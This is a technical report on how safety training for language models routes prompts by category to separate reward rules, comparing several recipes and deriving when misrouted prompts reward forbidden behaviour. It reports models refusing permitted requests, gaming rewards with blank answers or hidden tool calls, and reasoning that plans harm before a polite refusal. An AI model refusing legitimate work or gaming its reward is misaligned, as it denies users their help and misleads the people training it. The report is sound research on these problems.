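L(w) = (1/|D|) × Σ max(0, 1 + R_total(x, y_b) − R_total(x, y_a))

D is the set of comparisons, and |D| is their number. Each comparison has a prompt x, a better answer y_a and a worse answer y_b. Σ means the sum over all comparisons. If the better answer leads by at least one point, the expression after the comma is zero or negative, and the comparison adds nothing to the loss. If the lead is smaller, or the worse answer is ahead, the comparison adds the amount by which the lead falls short of one point.

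Suppose the reward model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 2 and a polite refusal a score of 1. Without any rules, this comparison contributes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 to the loss. If the weighted features then add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the instructions, the totals are 2.5 and 0.5. The refusal now leads by two points, so the loss is zero, and larger weights would not lower it further. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, a small penalty that keeps weights from growing unnecessarily. OpenAI describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences while interfering with the reward model's score as little as possible.

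There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, but the fitted weights are specific to one reward model. A reward model that scores refusals much higher needs different corrections from one that scores compliant answers higher, so a developer who switches reward models has to fit the weights again.

The developer can check the reward before starting reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues counted how often a worse answer outscored the ideal one on prompts not used in the fitting. With the large grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for comply prompts. The rate may be higher for comply prompts because the grader has trouble judging whether an answer is complete and accurate. The same grader also helped select the synthetic answers, so this check could miss errors that the grader makes consistently.

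### Weights set by hand

Mu and colleagues also tried fixed weights instead of fitted ones. They weighted only the five classes, using the values in the table above for every response type. They used these weights unchanged in one run and multiplied them by ten in another. The results below are for medium-sized models, which took about 0.5% of the compute of the large ones.

| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Permitted prompts not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
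|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data, no rules | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

(The published table appears to have the headings of its first two result columns swapped in these rows. The version here agrees with the paper's text.)

The hand-set weights led to more over-refusal than the fitted ones. With the weights multiplied by ten, the model was almost as safe as one trained on human safety data, and it refused far fewer permitted prompts. A developer can therefore get a usable reward without fitting weights, but has to find the right scale.

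The scale of the weights matters most for style. Under the original hand-set weights, an ideal refusal earns only 2/3 of a point more than one with style flaws. If the reward model scores a longer, chattier refusal a full point higher, that refusal gets the higher total reward. This is probably why only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten widens the gap to 6.7 points.

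The extra over-refusal may have a similar cause. Under the comply rubric, no class definition includes a statement of inability. Fitting can give that statement its own negative weight, but hand-set class weights can't, so under them a needless refusal loses points only for failing to answer the question. Mu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### One answer under three rubrics

Because the weights are set by hand, a single answer is easy to trace through the method. Suppose the model writes, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I'm not a counselor and I can't help with that, but it may be worth talking to one." The grader finds an apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, a disclaimer, a statement of inability and gentle encouragement to seek professional help, but no judgmental language or disallowed content.

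If the prompt asked for a method of suicide, the soft-refusal rubric applies. The answer has the required empathy and both required kinds of encouragement, along with the preferred disclaimer and statement of inability. It also avoids links, urgent commands and specific remedies. The rubric further requires a response to at least some part of the request, which is odd for a refusal. Responding to the person's distress presumably counts, because Mu and colleagues' sample of an ideal soft refusal does no more than that. The answer is therefore ideal and scores 1.

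If the prompt asked for malware, the hard-refusal rubric applies. The answer contains the required apology and statement of inability, but it goes beyond a brief refusal and recommends professional help, which is undesired here. Since the model rightly refused and only the style is wrong, the answer seems to fit the definition of "minimum acceptable style", which scores 1/3. The grader might instead decide that sympathy doesn't follow from a request for malware, which would make the answer an illogical completion with a score of −1/3.

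If the prompt asked for a story whose main character commits suicide, the comply rubric applies, because the policy permits fiction about self-harm. The model should have written the story, so its refusal counts as either unacceptable or, since the user never mentioned being sad, illogical. Both classes have a weight of −1/3.

| Prompt | Response type | Most likely class | Score from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
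| A method of suicide | Soft refusal | Ideal | 1 |
| Malware in C++ | Hard refusal | Minimum acceptable style | 1/3 |
| A story about a character who commits suicide | Comply | Unacceptable or illogical | −1/3 |

In practice, the scores would be less tidy because the grader returns probabilities and the reward model adds its own score. An answer with a 75% probability of being ideal, 19% of having minimum acceptable style and 6% of being unacceptable would get about 0.79 from the rules.

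### The 2024 experiment

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4 but trained on a much smaller mix of data. All three went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a common algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization).

- The helpful-only model had no safety data at any stage.
- For the human-data model, annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The ideal answers went into fine-tuning, and the ratings helped to train the reward model. (This was a second attempt, after an imbalance in the ratings had produced a model that refused every permitted test prompt.)
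- The rule-based model learned from the synthetic ideal answers in fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, its reward was the sum of the helpful-only reward model's score and the weighted features.

In the human evaluation, researchers from the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. An automated evaluation used the grader's propositions to judge answers to 1,338 other prompts. Two more tests used public prompts. One used the 198 safe questions from XSTest, and the other used 790 prompts that ModAPI had marked as unsafe from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

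| Result (%) | Helpful-only | Human data | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: no disallowed content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Human evaluation: permitted prompts not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| **Human evaluation: F1** | **95.8** | **91.7** | **97.1** |
| Automated evaluation: no disallowed content | 87.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Automated evaluation: permitted prompts not refused | 97.8 | 84.4 | 95.0 |
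| Automated evaluation: F1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| XSTest: safe questions not refused (judged by GPT-4) | 100.0 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| WildChat: safe answers (judged by the grader) | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| WildChat: safe answers (judged by ModAPI) | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| WildChat: safe answers (judged by Llama Guard 2) | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

These historical scores don't show how current models behave. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it wrote that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for disallowed content and that the test could no longer detect small improvements. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

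The rule-based model had the highest F1 in both evaluations. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of answers without disallowed content and the share of permitted prompts that the model didn't refuse. A point gained on either measure raises F1 by roughly the same amount, so the helpful-only model, which had no safety training, scores higher than the human-data model, which gave no disallowed content in the human evaluation. A developer who considers harmful answers much worse than needless refusals might prefer the human-data model.

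In the human evaluation, the rule-based model leads the human-data model by 5.4 points, well outside the margin of error. It leads the helpful-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that difference could be due to chance.

The safety percentages in the human evaluation also look better than they should because they are shares of all answers, and about 80% of the prompts were permitted ones that gave the model little reason to write anything harmful. The rule-based model's failure rate of 2.7% amounts to nine or ten of about 350 answers. If all of these were answers to the 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal, the model failed on roughly one in seven of those prompts. By the same calculation, the helpful-only model failed on nearly a third.

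WildChat gives a better picture of safety because all of its prompts had been marked as unsafe. Mu and colleagues call the rule-based model's safety comparable to that of the human-data model. This is generous, because ModAPI and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified about four times as many of the rule-based model's answers as unsafe (4% to 5%, compared with about 1%). But the test favors a cautious model, because some of the prompts that ModAPI marks as unsafe are permitted and there is no penalty for refusing them.

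Over-refusal looks like a small problem on XSTest, where the human-data model refused 4.5% of the questions, or about nine. In the human evaluation, which included the same questions, it refused just over 40 permitted prompts. If the human judges agreed with the automatic score on XSTest, the other 30 or so refusals came from the roughly 85 permitted prompts that ModAPI had picked out of real conversations. The human-data model would then have refused more than a third of these prompts, and the rule-based model closer to one in ten. Real boundary prompts seem to be a much harder test than XSTest questions such as how to kill a Python process.

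Mu and colleagues used only the safe questions in XSTest. The test also has 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses both sets, so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

The samples that Mu and colleagues published illustrate how the models' styles differ. When asked how to create a bomb, the helpful-only model refused but lectured the user. After a long role-play designed to get around its refusals, it supplied malicious code, while the other two models refused in one sentence. When asked for a method of suicide, the helpful-only model gave a US hotline number, and the human-data model told the user to reach out to someone but didn't mention professional help. Only the rule-based model's answer met the whole soft-refusal rubric. The human evaluation had no soft-refusal prompts, so it can't confirm this last advantage.

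Training on the rules did little or no damage to the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule-based model scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model and 75.6% for the human-data model. The standard errors are just under one point. The differences were also small on three other tests, which covered language, common sense and science.

### What the comparison leaves open

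The rule-based and human-data models differed in their supervised fine-tuning examples and category labels as well as their rewards. The human-data run used labels from annotators, while the rule-based run used automatic ones, and the two sets disagreed on about 12% of the training prompts. Mu and colleagues mention the disagreement but didn't rebalance the prompts, because they wanted both runs to use the same mix.

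The automatic labels were more permissive than the human labels, so the rule-based method penalized refusals on more prompts. That alone should make its model refuse less, even if the two kinds of reward were equally good. The experiment can't show how much of the drop in over-refusal came from the rules and how much from the labels. Running the rule-based method with the human labels would have separated the two effects.

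One result suggests that the rules have an effect of their own. When Mu and colleagues added them to the human-data reward model, over-refusal in a medium-sized model fell by 16 percentage points. The supervised fine-tuning data can't explain the drop, because it was the same in both runs. But the rules again came with the automatic labels, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

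Mu and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the automated evaluation. It uses the same propositions as the training and a grader of the same size. They reduced the overlap by using new prompts and replacing the fitted weights with yes-or-no thresholds. But if the grader fails to recognize some kind of harmful answer, the model may learn to give such answers and the evaluation will miss them. The human evaluation and the outside classifiers are therefore better evidence.

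Other researchers can check part of the work. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the 518 hand-labeled answers, the code for fitting the weights and some sample data, but not the code for training the models. Repeating the training would also take a lot of computing. Mu and colleagues estimate that with an open 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the grader, one full run would take 80 GPU-days at worst, and their five main experiments would take 400.

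Mu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks in which good behavior can be broken down into explicit propositions that are easy to judge. Refusals suit the method because a response either contains an apology or doesn't. Essay quality is much harder to break down this way, so they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. They also warn that moving safety judgments from people to a language model reduces human supervision and could amplify the grader's biases. They recommend testing the rules carefully and keeping some human data in the training.

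## Gates in later training recipes for reasoning models and agents

Researchers who built on rule-based rewards mostly kept the gate and dropped much of the rest. A typical recipe from 2025 or 2026 has one label per prompt, harmful or harmless, and one way of scoring answers for each label, instead of 21 propositions and fitted weights. Unlike the earlier work, most of these recipes train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Some train agents, which use tools such as a file system or a booking service.

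### One label and two scores

The reward usually has this form:

r(x, y) = f(y) × r_harmful(x, y) if prompt x has the label "harmful"

r(x, y) = f(y) × r_harmless(x, y) if prompt x has the label "harmless"

The format reward, f(y), is 1 if the output has its reasoning and its final answer in the required places, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted output gets no reward, however good its answer is. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) has about the simplest gate. GPT-4o judges every answer, using one set of instructions for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones.

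Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use two existing models as graders instead. Their recipe is called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), and it takes each prompt's label from the dataset the prompt came from. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API rates the answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, and the reward depends on the highest rating, s:

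r_harmful = 1 if s < 0.1, and 1 − s otherwise

On harmless prompts, the reward is the score from GRM, an open reward model trained on general preferences, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

On harmful prompts, nonsense can get the same reward as a good refusal, because the Moderation API rates only the answer. For a prompt about how to make a Molotov cocktail, "Cocktails are sweet" and a blank answer both get the full point. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers got shorter. The model stopped reasoning and also refused harmless requests.

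Kim and colleagues fixed this by mixing in harmless prompts. Some were ordinary requests, and others came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that language models rewrote to be harmless but still sound toxic. The paper calls these prompts "ambiguous", but they have no category of their own and get the harmless-prompt reward. Adding them lowered the refusal rate without making the model less safe.

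Kim and colleagues trained five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts each, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Versions trained on a larger share of harmful prompts resisted more attacks, but they also refused more of XSTest's safe questions and produced shorter reasoning. The resulting models balanced safety and over-refusal better than Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

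They also tested whether the two scores were needed by using GRM on the harmful prompts too. For a given level of safety, the single-reward and split-reward models refused about equally often. Splitting the reward produced a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more. So in this experiment, the gate gave the developer more control over the balance between safety and refusals but didn't clearly improve it. One likely reason is that GRM scores the prompt and answer together, so it can learn from human preferences that some requests deserve a refusal. This already makes it a kind of gate. The helpful-only reward model in OpenAI's 2024 experiment had no such training.

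### Grading the refusal, or the reasoning before it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, simplify the harmful-prompt score even further. They check only whether the model refused. Their training set has 3,000 harmful prompts and 3,000 harmless ones, plus the questions from XSTest, all labeled by source. An instruction added to each prompt tells the model to reason about the question's safety first and to write "Sorry, I can't comply" if it is unsafe. The rewards are

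harmful prompt: R = r_f V_f + r_a V_r

harmless prompt: R = r_f V_f − r_a V_r + R_h

V_f is 1 if the format is right, V_r is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and r_f and r_a are fixed numbers of points. R_h is a bonus for helpfulness. A reward model scores several answers to the same prompt, and an answer that doesn't refuse gets the bonus if it scores above the group's average. Below-average answers get no bonus but aren't penalized, so that a clumsy answer never scores worse than a refusal.

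Apart from the bonus, the model in effect earns marks for agreeing with the dataset's label, by refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

The refusal check searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "As an AI". It accepts a phrase anywhere in the answer, so a good condolence letter could count as a refusal. A harmful answer that opens with an apology could also count as one, and no other part of the reward checks for harmful content. Zhang and colleagues list the string matching as a limitation.

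| Model | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Permitted prompts answered, CoCoNot | Change in GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

These are large safety gains for fewer than 200 training steps, but the claim that AlphaAlign breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness is too strong. The largest model refused more permitted prompts than before, and the Llama model lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The safety test also applies the phrase check before a separate classifier judges the answer, so it may miss some of the same errors that the reward misses.

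A reward on the final answer leaves the reasoning ungraded. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) looked for outputs in which only the reasoning or only the final answer was safe, such as reasoning that works out how to help with a crime, followed by a polite refusal. On 500 harmful prompts, this mismatch occurred in 15% of outputs from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and in 5.8% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call it "deceptive safety alignment", though it need not involve intent to deceive.

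Their recipe, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), grades both parts on harmful prompts:

R_harmful = ½ × R_cot × R_SA + ½ × R_ans

R_cot and R_ans are a safety classifier's scores for the reasoning and the answer. R_SA rewards the model for recognizing the harmful intent early. It equals 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the number before the first one in which the model recognizes the harm and turns away from it. If the model never does this, R_SA is 0. For example, if the model first does this in the third of ten sentences, R_SA is 0.8. With R_cot at 0.9 and R_ans at 1, the total is 0.86. A model that writes the same safe answer but never recognizes the harm gets 0.5.

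For harmless prompts, SARA grades only the answer, not the reasoning. A language model rates the answer's degree of refusal from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of that rating. The prompt's category therefore determines both which part of the output the graders look at and which criteria they use. The training set has 1,000 harmful prompts from one dataset and 1,000 harmless prompts from another, which was built to provoke needless refusals.

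After training, the DeepSeek model's share of safe answers rose from 79.8% to 95.4%, and its share of outputs with conflicting parts fell from 15% to 3.6%. Its helpfulness score on a hard subset of OR-Bench rose from 67.6 to 91.2. On ordinary prompts, RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, did about as well (98.8% safe answers and 3.7% conflicts), so the case for grading the reasoning is less clear there. SARA did better under attack, where 14.7% of its outputs had conflicting parts, compared with 29.1% for RECAP.

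*RAPO* (2026) also grades the reasoning, but for both labels. It grades the final answer against one of two sets of criteria, depending on the label, and requires a more detailed safety analysis for more complex prompts, even harmless ones.

### Keeping safety training from spreading to harmless prompts

Separate rewards still update the same weights, so training on harmful prompts can change how the model treats harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports this effect. Its gate was similar to the one in TARS, with moderation scores for harmful prompts and helpfulness scores for harmless ones, but its reward for harmful prompts also covered the reasoning. Training on that reward made the model's reasoning on harmless prompts more harmful and its answers to them less helpful. The paper attributes part of the over-refusal to the KL penalty, a common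 training term that limits how far the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model. Harmful and harmless prompts shared a single limit on this drift, although they needed different amounts.

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a prompt's label, harmful or harmless, to choose the KL penalty as well as the reward. Their method, Beacon, applies an extra penalty only on harmless prompts, which keeps the model close to its old behavior on those prompts and leaves it free to change on harmful ones.

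Beacon's reward comes from a reward model that gives each output separate scores for safety, utility and honesty:

harmful prompt: R = f × safety

harmless prompt: R = f × min(safety, average of safety, utility and honesty)

Here f is again the format reward. On a harmless prompt, an answer can't score higher than its safety score, however useful it is. A clear explanation of how to steal a base that scores 0.9 on all three measures gets a reward of 0.9. A needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty gets 0.5. That penalty is fairly mild because the refusal's safety and honesty scores still raise the average. A perfectly safe and honest refusal with no utility would get two thirds of a point, whereas taking the lowest of the three scores would give it zero.

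The method also deals with a weakness of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind several of these recipes. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes the advantage of each from its score:

A = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If all the answers in a group are equally unsafe, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The gate has chosen the right criteria and the grader has applied them correctly, but the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a safe-or-unsafe score, the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is

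P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the probability that a single answer is safe. With eight answers and p at 5%, about a third of groups contain both kinds. At 1%, only about 8% do. Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups in their preliminary study were entirely unsafe. They added a second training signal for harmful prompts, which teaches the model to imitate a safe answer written in advance. This raised the share of safe answers during training from 24% to 50%. OpenAI's synthetic refusals for GPT-4 served much the same purpose.

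One of their experiments comes close to testing the gate alone. Using Qwen3-8B, they removed the category-specific reward, the extra KL penalty on harmless prompts, or both, and measured how often the model refused XSTest's safe questions:

| Refusals of safe questions | No extra KL penalty | Extra KL penalty on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No category-specific reward | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Category-specific reward | 6.6% | 1.2% |

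Each use of the label cut over-refusal by about half or more, and the two together cut it by more than 90%. This is good evidence that a gate can help, though it comes from one model and 250 questions. Chen and colleagues also don't specify what replaced the category-specific reward. Presumably they used the safety score for every prompt, which is a weak baseline. A general preference model, which did well in the TARS experiment, would have been a stronger comparison.

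(The same results include an average safety error of 2.36% for the model with 14.4% over-refusal. The paper's main results average three harm tests and XSTest, and by that method the figure would have to be at least 3.6%. The over-refusal rates are easier to interpret.)

With every component in place, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 4.0% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test, down from 35.1% before training. Plain GRPO lowered the rate only to 27.7%. Over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 1.2%, a difference of about two questions.

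### Sensitive prompts

The recipes so far treat refusing and answering as the only two options and assume that one of them is right. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two categories, "harmful" prompts and "sensitive" ones, which are boundary prompts, again from OR-Bench. A response can earn up to 1.5 points in either category, all for safety if the prompt is harmful, but 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for complying with the request if it is sensitive. Qwen3Guard judges both safety and compliance.

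| Answer | Harmful prompt | Sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses safely | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Complies safely | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complies unsafely | 0 | 1.0 |

Any safe answer to a harmful prompt gets full marks, even if it isn't a refusal. On sensitive prompts, a needless refusal loses two thirds of the points. The published formula gives an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt more points than a safe refusal, which seems unintended.

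The model can search a document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories while it reasons, and training is meant to teach it when a search is worthwhile. Its reward drops by 0.4 points for each faulty search and is zero if it invents a rule or breaks the format. Wang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples with and without searches, then used reinforcement learning with about two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones.

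During reinforcement learning, the model searched more and more often. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.1 points for each search on a sensitive prompt, and within 50 steps the model had stopped searching on those prompts altogether. The small penalty probably had such a large effect because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four answers in a group score 1.5 and the other four score 1.4, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the scores were 1.5 and 0. The team eventually left the reward unchanged and gave more weight to the advantages of whichever behavior was rarer in the group.

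For Qwen3-8B, the average safety score rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, and average over-refusal fell from 5.1% to 4.3%. The drop in over-refusal came entirely from OR-Bench, where refusals fell from 15.1% to 5.2%. On the other four over-refusal tests, the trained model refused more than the original, for example 5.6% instead of 3.2% on XSTest. Since the sensitive training prompts also came from OR-Bench, the model may have learned the style of that collection better than the general distinction. Qwen3Guard was also the judge in both training and testing. Still, reinforcement learning reduced over-refusal on all five tests compared with the imitation stage.

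Agents raise a different problem, because an action can be legitimate and still need the user's approval. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, use three categories with three response types:

| Category | Example | Rewarded behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reserve a science-fiction book | Use the tool without asking |
| Sensitive | Delete temporary files | Ask for confirmation, then follow the reply |
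| Malicious | Extract all access credentials and email them | Refuse, and use no tool |

A language model generated 20,000 user prompts from templates for these roles, which also supplied the labels. People then spot-checked the results. The reward is 1 if the agent's behavior fits the category and the format is right, and 0 otherwise.

For sensitive prompts, the training environment plays the user and replies "yes" or "no" at random. The agent earns the point only if it asks and then acts after a "yes" or holds back after a "no". An agent that asked but always went ahead would lose the point about half the time. For malicious prompts, Sha and colleagues at first penalized only formal tool calls. The model then tried to use tools without the usual call markers, so the researchers trained a classifier to check that the answer was a refusal.

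The recipe also sorts the tools. A malicious tool may return text with hidden instructions, and the agent should then warn the user and ask before doing anything else. The reward is the same as for a sensitive prompt. If the simulated user replies "yes", the agent must carry out the suspicious action to earn the point, which is questionable behavior to teach.

The results depend heavily on the test. On the researchers' own tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for both user and tool threats refused 99.2% of malicious prompts, up from 5.6% before training. It also handled 86.2% of sensitive prompts correctly. The untrained model had handled none correctly, presumably because it had never learned to request confirmation. On Agent Security Bench, a public test, training raised the model's score only from 31.9 to 43.5, while using instructions in the prompt without any training gave a score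 of 91.5.

After safety training, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.3% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the public benchmark the paper uses to measure usefulness, and from 74.8% to 42.2% on the "live" version. Only the researchers' own usefulness test showed an improvement, from 75.0 to 94.6. The paper still concludes that safety training preserved the agents' usefulness. The agent seems to have learned the behavior that its training categories called for but lost some of its general skill with tools.

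### Beam, an industrial example

Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, used a two-way gate in 2026 to train its model Beam. A language model judges whether each answer fulfills the request, refuses it or "pivots", which means helping with a different goal, such as prevention or finding support. The label determines which of these pass:

| Label of the request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
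| Harmless | Answered | Refused or pivoted |
| Harmful | Refused or pivoted | Answered |

The prompts range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and even those in the gray area have to be classified as one or the other. Reflection's safety tests use a similar rule, and they count a request as "answered" even if the response addresses only part of it or leaves out details, so a careful, general answer to a harmful request fails even if it contains nothing dangerous. Reflection accepts this as a conservative choice. Asking for clarification passes if the request is harmless and fails if it is harmful, whereas Sha and colleagues reward an agent for checking with the user on sensitive requests.

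The judge also gets information that depends on the kind of task. In a long conversation, it gets the earlier turns. When an agent has to decide whether to use a tool, the judge is given the action that would be unsafe. For a disguised request, the judge gets the original plain request, while Beam gets only the disguised version. Without the plain request, the judge could miss that an answer fulfills a harmful request written in code or placed next to an innocent question.

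Reflection used five harmful prompts for every harmless one. It dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning, which makes sense because the model learns little from a group of equally good answers in GRPO-style training.

The safety training produced a separate "teacher" model. Reflection then combined this teacher with another one, trained for general abilities, through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teachers. The changes below are relative to the preceding stage:

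| Stage | Refusing or pivoting on harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |
| Both stages (calculated) | +3.5% | −1.6% |

Reinforcement learning made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Distillation then reversed about half of the safety gain and most of the over-refusal. Reflection saw the same pattern in several rounds of training. The 1:5 mix is a plausible cause of the changes during reinforcement learning, since a larger share of harmful prompts also led to more refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But Reflection gives no comparison with a different mix, so the cause remains uncertain.

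In early experiments, Reflection also increased the teacher's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the method. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1% (both relative changes). A larger model may be better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones that resemble them. If so, a given gate would probably cause less over-refusal in a much larger model than in experiments like those above, which used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

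| Type of request | Desired behavior | How often Beam did this |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Gray area, permitted | Answer | 70.8% |
| Gray area, harmful | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

Beam makes most of its mistakes in the gray areas, and it fails to answer nearly three in ten of the permitted requests there. These tests cover only safety-related topics. On 100,000 prompts from a version of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, Beam refused 2.3% and pivoted on 1.1%, much like other open-weight models.

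### The designs compared

| Recipe | Source of the label | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on other prompts | Harmful share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARS (Kim and colleagues) | Source dataset | Low moderation score for the answer | Preference model's score | 10% to 90% |
| AlphaAlign (Zhang and colleagues) | Source dataset | Refusal phrase | No refusal phrase, plus a bonus for helpfulness | About 50% |
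| SARA (Zhou and colleagues) | Source dataset | Safe reasoning, early recognition of harm and a safe answer | Low refusal rating | 50% |
| Beacon (Chen and colleagues) | Source dataset | Safety score | Average of safety, utility and honesty, capped at the safety score | Not given |
| Adaptive Safe Context Learning (Wang and colleagues) | Source dataset | 1.5 points for safety | Sensitive: 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for compliance | About 29% |
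| Agent recipe (Sha and colleagues) | Template used to generate the prompt | Refusal without tool use | Benign: tool use without asking. Sensitive: confirmation first | Balanced across three categories |
| Beam (Reflection) | Apparently set when the task was created | Refusal or pivot | Answer | About 83% |

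## What a prompt in the wrong category rewards

When a gate misroutes a prompt, it assigns the prompt to a different category from the one the policy specifies, so the grader applies the wrong rubric to every answer. Sometimes this rewards behavior the policy forbids, and sometimes it makes almost no difference. A short calculation shows when each happens. The calculation is original to this report, as are all derivations, tables and worked examples below that don't name a source.

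### The break-even error rate

Take one kind of prompt, such as requests to classify hateful texts, and two ways to respond. The right behavior is to classify the text, and the wrong one is to refuse. Three numbers matter:

- e is the share of these prompts that the gate misroutes.
- G is the number of points by which the right rubric scores the right behavior above the wrong one.
- W is the number of points by which the wrong rubric scores the wrong behavior above the right one.

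On correctly routed prompts, which make up a share 1 − e, the right behavior leads by G points. On the others, it trails by W points. Its average lead is

(1 − e)G − eW

Training favors the right behavior as long as this is positive, which means

e < G / (G + W)

The break-even error rate is 50% if G and W are equal, and 75% if G is three times W. If W is zero or negative, the wrong rubric doesn't favor the wrong behavior, so no error rate can reverse the preference.

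The formula assumes that the model can't distinguish the misrouted prompts from others of the same kind. If it can, those prompts are in effect a separate kind with an error rate near 100%. The formula also assumes that the effect on the model is proportional to the difference in score, which isn't true of every training algorithm.

### The two directions of error under rule-based rewards

The class weights that Mu and colleagues set by hand make the formula easy to apply. An ideal answer scores 1, an unacceptable one scores −1/3, and one with disallowed content scores −1.

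| Prompt | Rubric applied | Right behavior | Wrong behavior | Lead of the right behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Comply (correct) | Answer: 1 | Refusal: −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Permitted | Hard refusal (wrong) | Answer: −1/3 | Refusal: 1 | −4/3 |
| Harmful | Hard refusal (correct) | Refusal: 1 | Harmful answer: −1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Comply (wrong) | Refusal: −1/3 | Harmful answer: −1 | 2/3 |

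For permitted prompts, G and W are both 4/3, so the preference flips if the gate misroutes more than half of them. At an error rate of 12%, the average lead of answering falls from 1.33 points to 1.01, so the model should still learn to answer, but more slowly.

For harmful prompts, G is 2 and W is −2/3. Even if the gate sent them all to the comply rubric, a refusal would still score 2/3 of a point higher than complying, because all three rubrics penalize disallowed content in the answer, however the gate classifies the prompt.

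The second check works only if the grader detects the harmful content. If it doesn't, complete bomb-making instructions count as an ideal answer under the comply rubric and score 1. If the grader misses a fraction m of harmful answers, their average score is −1 + 2m, which is higher than the refusal's −1/3 when m is above one third. The grader's 96.9% accuracy on disallowed content suggests a much lower miss rate overall. But the gate and the grader may fail on the same prompts, such as requests written in code.

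The check also makes permitted prompts more vulnerable, because the grader can mistake a harmless depiction for disallowed content. If it makes this mistake on 20% of good answers to a given kind of boundary prompt, G falls to 0.93 and W rises to 1.47. The preference then flips at an error rate of 39% instead of 50%.

### The effect of the reward model

In OpenAI's method, the score from the rules is added to that of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Suppose the reward model scores an answer h points above a refusal. This adds h to the lead of answering under every rubric. The break-even rates become

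permitted prompts: (4/3 + h) / (8/3)

harmful prompts: (2 − h) / (4/3)
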